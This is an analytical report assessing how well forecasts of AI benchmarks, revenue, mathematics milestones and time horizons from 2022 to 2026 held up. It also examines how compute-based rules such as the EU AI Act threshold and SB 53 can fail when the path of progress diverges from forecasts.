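Forecasting how much solar power people will use is harder than forecasting its cost. Farmer and Lafond extended solar's growth trend and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. As of 2026, the actual share is only a small fraction of that. They presented the figure as a simple extrapolation without error estimates, and warned that production was more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* describes the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars as particularly hard to project, partly because it depends on many non-technical factors that vary between countries.

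### What carries over to AI

The reasons for starting with a numerical trend, and for widening error ranges with the forecast horizon, also apply to AI. There is also some direct evidence that AI progress has been regular. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, combined several measures, including benchmarks, into one index and found exponential growth at a roughly constant rate over long periods. But the paper was published in January 2025, before the recent acceleration in time horizons.

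AI forecasters face a choice much like the one between Wright's and Moore's laws. A trend line through benchmark scores predicts progress from time, as Moore's law does, while a scaling law predicts it from compute, much as Wright's law predicts it from production. The two forecasts can agree as long as compute grows steadily, but if chip shortages or regulation slow that growth, the time-based forecast won't account for the slowdown. A forecaster who uses compute must still choose the form of the model. *The structure of technological learning* shows that reasonable models of electrolyser costs give materially different projections even when they assume the same learning rate.

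The size of the errors applies less well to AI. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily, and among the faster ones the noise, K, was roughly three-quarters of the yearly drift. If AI followed the same pattern, a threshold that a six-year trend placed five years away would typically arrive a little over two years early or late. Correcting for the larger errors observed in practice raises that to about three years.

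No one has tested that pattern on a technology improving as fast as AI. The fastest improvement in the sample was in DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year.

That price is still the closest AI equivalent to the cost of a watt of solar capacity, because it keeps performance fixed. Most measures of capability don't keep it fixed, since researchers replace tests that become too easy for models. The cost data have this problem too. Television sets improved greatly but were still counted as one unit each, and Farmer and Lafond think better units would have made their forecasts more accurate. But a dollar per watt meant the same thing in 2020 as in 1980, and no AI test has stayed useful for nearly that long.

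The threshold is also clearer for costs than for AI capabilities. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor whose price is a third of solar's and stays flat on average. On the central forecast, solar becomes cheaper after ln(3) ÷ 0.10 = 11 years, and anyone can check whether it has. AI forecasters have not agreed on what level of capability to use as the threshold.

The most serious difference between AI and technologies such as solar panels is feedback, because AI already does part of the research that improves it. Computers are a partial precedent, since engineers use them to design better chips. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less. With AI, feedback could accelerate the trend within a few years, and the error formula doesn't account for a drift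 that keeps increasing.

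## How accurate recent AI forecasts have been

AI has a much shorter forecasting record than solar panels or transistors, but many forecasts from 2022 to 2025 can now be checked. They mostly concern benchmark scores, revenue and single milestones one to three years ahead, and most were too low.

The oldest large exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast well and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants last changed their forecasts in October 2022, and 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

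Two later exercises cover shorter periods. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Its 421 respondents were volunteers, mostly recruited through X and a newsletter, and their median date for HLMI was 2030. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, started in June 2025 with more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

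### Benchmark scores

The tournament's participants badly underestimated language models. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
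| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Giving a low probability to something that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake, since events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all four. Even if the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would only equal that of the least likely one, which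 was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The experts may just have been unlucky, but that is harder to believe of the superforecasters.

AI Digest's respondents had to forecast only one year ahead, and they did much better. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the error in log-odds, where a minus sign means the forecast was too low.

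| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | does not apply |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | −0.6 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | −1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | +0.5 |

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a human expert. The result of 1.13 is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. If so, the forecast was too low.

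The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly because some people answered after OpenAI announced o3's score of 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered earlier. Their median was therefore too low by at least 17 points.

On Cybench, a set of hacking contests, the error was about half of a year's progress. Epoch AI suggests, based on respondents' written reasons, that many didn't extend the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence of hacking ability would bring scrutiny.

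SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Starting from o3's 71.7%, respondents expected about twice as much progress in log-odds as there was, though the error looks small in percentage points. Some reasoned that companies train their models hard for this test, which is true, and that scores climb quickly on the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks only 5% to 10% of the test's problems are faulty, so it doesn't know why progress stopped short of 90%.

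LEAP's benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low, some by years. In 2025, only 23% of its experts and 6% of the public expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, expected more progress than most members, yet he forecast a score of only 32% for the end of 2026. The 94% came from a new version of the test, so comparing it with his forecast overstates his error, but models had already passed 32% on the old version by the end of 2025, a year earlier than he forecast.

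In late 2025 the panel also forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025, which would be eight correct answers. The forecast was clearly too low, but there are too few problems to tell precisely by how much.

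The panel repeated the mistake with METR's time horizons. In April and May 2026, it forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

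We can work out the growth rate in the median expert's forecast. With 8.4 months between the opening of the survey and the end of the year,

doubling time = 8.4 ÷ log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) = 7.1 months

This doubling time is almost exactly the long-run average that METR published in March 2025, but by 2026 several estimates were closer to four months. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours. Todd forecast about six hours, and he considers that on track.

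The experts' forecast for later years implies a sharp slowdown. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030. If the horizon grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030, each doubling would take more than three years. The 3.4-hour and 2030 medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert held both views, but a planner who used both would be assuming a slowdown that the panel's summary doesn't mention. The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, and the median member of the public expected it in 2037.

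### Revenue, risk and public opinion

AI Digest's respondents were least accurate about revenue. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Some of this error came from the survey, which gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the number in the survey. If respondents had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, the median would have been about $22 billion, and the outdated number would explain nearly half of the error, measured as a ratio. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold.

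Revenue forecasts for 2026 have also been too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year. Todd's count, which mixes gross and net revenue, had passed $100 billion by July. AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025 overestimated the pace of progress overall, but its revenue forecast for 2026 was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for all frontier companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

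AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to create chemical, biological or nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. On the third question, many respondents doubted that a model could design a new threat, but the higher rating also applied if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Forecasts of a company's own ratings also depend partly on what the company decides to rate, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before forecasts about it could be scored.

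Forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue, but some of their forecasts about society were too high. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters in his review expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right so far.

### The mathematics milestone

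The largest error in a date was about mathematics. In the December 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in about 2054, according to Todd. The question gave the example of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis among the problems that AI helped to resolve that year.

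The median doesn't show how surprised each researcher should have been. A researcher who assumed the same chance every year and a median wait of 30 years would give the event about a 4% chance of happening within the first 21 months. Giving only a 4% chance to something that then happens is a bad miss, but a careful forecaster can make one. The more serious problem is that half of a large group of specialists gave dates later than 2054.

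The median date for the milestone is also oddly late compared with the same survey series' median for HLMI, which was 2047 in the 2023 round. By these dates, machines would do every task better than human workers several years before one solved a famous mathematics problem. Both forecasts could be right, since a system could outperform every mathematician and still fail at problems that none of them has solved. But the order suggests that respondents gave little thought to how the two questions are related.

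LEAP members came closer when they considered the Millennium Prize problems in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the medians for 2030 were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

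The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He started from the problems' discouraging history. They had been open for about a century on average, and mathematicians had solved only one. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark early in 2025 by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that a solution might be a year and a half away. That estimate was only a few months too early. Mayland supposed that other panellists either hadn't seen the remark or had given more weight to the question's detailed conditions.

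The official scoring rule can give good scores to forecasts that underestimated AI. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. If the Forecasting Research Institute applies this rule as Mayland reads it, the question for 2027 will resolve as "no" and his 2% forecast will get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off", but under the official rule it would score 0.005. The one earlier prize was awarded seven years after publication, and a similar delay would make even the 2030 question resolve as "no".

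For someone deciding what to do about AI, the date the proof was produced matters more than the date it was certified. Nearly all of these forecasters predicted a date later than that of the proof.

Mathematicians were surprised too. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to more than 100 open problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses over the next few days. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that seemed to have nothing in common. People with strong feelings are more likely to send in a reaction, so the collection doesn't measure how widespread the surprise was. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an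 hour, with little or no human help.

Todd says his own forecast was wrong because he didn't expect models to reach the top of FrontierMath so soon, and because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many people shared the second assumption, and nobody could test it until models began to produce new results. Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, which helps developers train models to write them. Work in most jobs can't be checked this way, so the error about mathematics doesn't imply that researchers' dates for HLMI are also decades too late.

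### Dates that are still open

A few narrower date forecasts have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, though a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Cowen's date looks right, but parity here means that the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's, and a small test can miss a real difference.

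No forecast of a final threshold has resolved in that way, though a few have deadlines soon. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". OpenAI's Sam Altman thought AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. People could disagree about whether either prediction came true.

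LEAP's members gave much later dates in spring 2026. The question defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The headline date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. To find the year with an overall chance of 50%, we need the year F by which the conditional chance is

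0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%

which is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, or about 2057. This is approximate, because it combines medians that may come from different experts.

Even when such questions resolve, they may reveal little. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he doesn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, too close to show which group understood AI better. If he does, both groups will score very badly.

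LEAP's question about progress scenarios will also be hard to score, because panellists forecast what share of the panel will choose slow, moderate or rapid progress in 2030, rather than how likely each scenario is. Suppose a panellist sees a 51% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 49% chance that nobody will. Her expected share is 51%, but the actual share will be 0% or 100%, so her forecast will look badly wrong either way.

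Critics objected that the slow scenario isn't slow, since in it AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A co-author of the survey replied that panellists choose the scenario that fits best, so "slow" also covers anything slower. That makes the question answerable, but a vote for "slow" in 2030 could then mean steady progress or none. METR's 27-hour horizon suggests that models have already passed the scenario's programming level, at least on tasks tidier than most freelance work.

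### Who forecast best

Across all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at around the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions were about. The result is a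 good reason to start with a trend line, but it doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten people on the AI questions.

Experts did better than superforecasters on those AI questions, perhaps because they knew more about AI. But climate experts were also more optimistic about their own field than superforecasters were, and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, their forecasts will look good only when their field speeds up.

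In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain. If people with early dates for human-level AI understood AI progress better, their short-term forecasts should have been more accurate.

A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to take decades if she thinks benchmarks leave out most of what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. He and Eli Lifland of AI 2027 disagree mainly about how much we can learn from benchmarks, so next year's scores can't settle their disagreement.

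The test is also weak because the two groups weren't very different. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so most of the "later" group still gave early dates by the standards of the wider field. A comparison with researchers who expect HLMI in 2080 might have given a different result. The 2022 tournament had a wider range of opinion, and the correlation between short-run accuracy and participants' estimates of long-term risks, such as human extinction, was also close to zero. But that correlation doesn't cover arrival dates, and many of the questions used to score accuracy weren't about AI.

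Todd ranks company leaders' expectations as more accurate than those of experts, superforecasters and the public. The prominent predictions that AI Forecast Ledger tracks are less consistent with this ranking. The failed ones include predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and the only successful one was of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Leaders have done best at predicting narrow technical milestones that their own researchers were already working towards.

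### Why so many forecasts were too low

Many of the errors could come from misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd says that nobody could tell in early 2025, and many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so a forecaster who did the same would have been too low on mathematics, programming, hacking and time horizons. Ten low forecasts from 2025 are therefore closer to one or two independent mistakes than to ten, and they are weak evidence that people have a permanent tendency to underestimate AI.

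The timing of a review can also make forecasts look too low. Todd published his in October 2026, when several of the forecasts were for the end of that year or for 2030. If a quantity can only rise, as a record score does, a reviewer can tell that a forecast was too low as soon as the quantity passes it, but can't tell that it was too high until the deadline. Suppose there are ten forecasts for December, five too low and five too high. In October, a reviewer may find that results have already passed three or four of the low ones, while all the high ones still look possible.

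Todd graded forecasts for 2026 and 2030 before their deadlines, so his verdict on them is partly provisional. Early grading can't explain the tournament's low probabilities, or the revenue and Cybench forecasts for 2025, because those had reached their deadlines. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and five of them were his own. Three of those five were within his stated range, and the other two were much too low.

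The exercises are hard to compare. AI Digest's respondents volunteered for a survey about fast AI progress and forecast one year ahead, while the tournament's participants forecast nearly three years ahead and finished a month before ChatGPT appeared. The volunteers' better results on benchmarks could be because they knew more, because they were forecasting a shorter period, or because o3 arrived while they were still answering. None of the exercises has yet tested the same people over both one year and ten.

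Scoring a path forecast lets the forecaster find and correct mistakes. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had stopped giving too little weight to the faster trend and misreading small gains in low scores, and that his forecasts improved afterwards. LEAP's members have also raised their expectations. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 means a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been less accurate than the experts on AI benchmarks in 2022, raised their average about twice as much.

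The correction was incomplete, since the time-horizon forecast from the same spring survey assumed a seven-month doubling time. But raising every forecast by the size of the last error would be a poor fix, because people who expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep climbing steeply overshot.

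## How the wrong path misleads policy when the date is right

A government can know exactly when AI will cross a final threshold and still act too late, because many harms become possible before then. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. On all three paths, the time horizon grows from 1 hour to 2,048 hours in 72 months, so a forecaster who predicts 2,048 hours at month 72 is right on each path. The government starts work on a safety policy when the horizon reaches 32 hours, and the policy takes 24 months to come into force. A serious harm becomes possible at 512 hours.

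| Illustrative event | Steady path | Late surge | Early surge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon reaches 32 hours and work starts | month 33 | month 60 | month 15 |
| Policy comes into force | month 57 | month 84 | month 39 |
| Harm becomes possible | month 59 | month 68 | month 27 |
| Horizon reaches 2,048 hours | month 72 | month 72 | month 72 |
| Result | 2 months to spare | 16 months late | 12 months late |

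On the steady path, each of the eleven doublings takes about six and a half months. In the late surge, the horizon takes five years to reach 32 hours and then doubles every two months. In the early surge, the first nine doublings take three months each, and the last two take a combined 45 months.

Four doublings separate 32 hours from 512 hours. If each takes d months and the policy takes L months, then

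months to spare = 4 × d − L

With a lead time of 24 months, the policy is in time only if those four doublings take at least six months each on average. This condition doesn't depend on the date of the final threshold. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, the policy would be almost ten months late.

Starting on a fixed date wouldn't solve the problem. A government that expected the steady path and began in month 33 regardless would have 11 months to spare in the late surge. In the early surge, work would begin six months after the harm became possible.

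AI progress can also differ from the forecast path in ways other than speed. It can come from an unexpected source, abilities can arrive in an unexpected order, laboratories can be far ahead of their public models, and freely downloadable models can catch up sooner or later than expected. The policy problem is best documented for the source of progress. The other three surprises have also happened, but most of the policy failures they could cause are still only plausible.

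### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union originally designed its AI Act around the uses of AI systems. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes how lawmakers added a parallel set of rules after large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT emerged while they were still working on the Act. The drafters needed to know that people would soon use a single model for thousands of different purposes, and an accurate date for AGI wouldn't have helped them foresee that.

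The added rules depend on training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for "frontier" models at 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Both laws use compute as a stand-in for capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, describes this as reasonable when the EU drafted its rules. Pretraining then made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a better model.

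Reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and capability from September 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o, probably the model it was built on, scored 48%. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining. Some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer before answering, which uses no training compute. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that growth in the compute used to run models could undermine rules that depend on training compute.

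According to Epoch AI, the best models overall have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while models without reasoning have gained only 6. A regulator who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed much of the reason for the faster growth.

Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that, on that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the actual model is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Someone who correctly expected a model of GPT-5's ability in 2025, but extended the old trend, would have overestimated its compute, the quantity that both laws measure, by a factor of about 15.

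Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the saving with round numbers. A developer might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training could give equal performance at about a ninth of the total cost.

The next table compares four models using data from Epoch AI. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

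| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. It falls below both compute thresholds, while GPT-4, a much weaker model, is above the EU's. The European Commission can designate models below its threshold as systemic risks, including Kimi K2.5, but officials first have to notice them.

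The EU threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would let developers contest the "systemic" label. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

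A higher threshold would free the weaker models from the extra duties, but it would also miss more of the efficient ones. A lower threshold would do the reverse. Epoch AI thinks regular updates to the threshold could work if the only change were more efficient pretraining. Such updates are probably not enough when developers also change how they train, for example by having a small model learn from the outputs of a large one whose compute the rules may not count.

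The mismatch between the rules and the path of progress is well documented, but harm from it is harder to show. Showing it would require a case in which a dangerous model received no scrutiny because of its low compute and then did damage that scrutiny would have prevented.

Unlike capability tests, compute thresholds can still be applied before training starts, because a developer already knows roughly how much compute it will use. The European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pretraining. New abilities are also still likely to appear first at the developers that spend the most. A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, as long as regulators don't treat everything below it as safe.

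### The size of the largest training run

Regulators who rely on compute also need to know how much of it developers are using, and the public estimates conflict. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no leading AI company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They judged that AI companies' compute was otherwise growing about as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. If they are right, companies used their extra chips for things other than a much larger training run, and AI still progressed rapidly that year.

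They attach "extremely wide uncertainty" to the estimate, and conflicts between other figures show why. A low-precision estimate from Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make Grok 4's 2025 run about eight times as large. But Epoch AI has also guessed that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would probably make the two runs similar in size.

Developers have disclosed little. In March 2025 Anthropic told the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. In December 2026 the company disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outsiders had generally assumed more. For instance, a commenter on *My picture of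 the present in AI* guessed about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos model, although Mythos could still be one of the exceptions.

If Anthropic counts compute as SB 53 does, most of its 2026 models fall below the California law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The practical effect may be small, because the company still has duties under the law if it has trained even one model above the threshold. But a lawmaker who chose that threshold to cover every leading model would have missed most of one leading company's releases that year.

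### Limits on pretraining loss

A cap on pretraining loss could fail for a similar reason. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits, based on loss and other measures, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Developers have not adopted such a cap, so any failure is hypothetical, but past models show how it would have worked.

GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, about 0.90, but scored 149. A limit prohibiting models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan uses these figures to argue against relying on loss alone. Such a limit could also push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

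Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also warn, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, that under a cap researchers would keep finding better training methods that their companies couldn't fully use. If a company then broke the agreement, or the limit were relaxed, capability could jump most of the way back to the old trend. The policy would then have caused something like the late surge in the first table.

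Larsen and colleagues support the cap anyway. They argue that the delay gives people more time to prepare and that the jump might never happen if companies lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to limit the build-up of unused methods as well.

### A jump in exploiting software flaws

An overall forecast of capability can be accurate while one dangerous ability arrives early. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported continued improvement on short hacking challenges and a significant gain on simulated attacks with many steps.

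Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On the steady path in the first table, the policy had two months to spare, so if a harm became possible seven months early, the policy would be five months late.

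Most of this evidence concerns exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the increase may reflect more searching. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

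Defenders can repair a flaw as soon as they find it, whereas attackers also need a way to exploit it. Defenders may therefore gain time if AI gets better at finding flaws first, but organisations have less time to install each repair if it gets better at exploiting them first. A security agency cannot infer from an AGI date which will happen.

The UK government estimates that AI's hacking capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Four doublings would take 32 months at the old rate but only 16 at the new one, so a policy that takes 24 months to put in place would go from being ready before the fourth doubling to being eight months late.

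Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, argues that the size of the jump over other models matters less than what AI can now do and how fast it is improving. He suspects that people had not been paying attention to AI and hacking. His argument is right for deciding how strong defences should be today, but the deviation from trend still helps in judging how much extra time to allow in the next plan.

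Mythos Preview was a documented surprise, but it led to no documented policy failure. As sceptics noted, GPT-5.5 launched without causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic's restricted release gave some defenders a head start. But that head start depended on one company's decision, and a competitor might have decided differently.

### Capability that laboratories have not released

Public models lag behind the most capable systems because companies test and use new systems internally before releasing them. Even test results for a single named model can be out of date. Epoch AI found that some published results for Mythos Preview came from an early internal version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger.

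A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast:

internal horizon = public horizon × 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose public models have a 27-hour horizon and the best internal model is three months ahead. Its horizon is about 36 hours if horizons double every seven months, and 48 hours if they double every 3.6 months. If the internal model is six months ahead, the figures are 49 and 86 hours.

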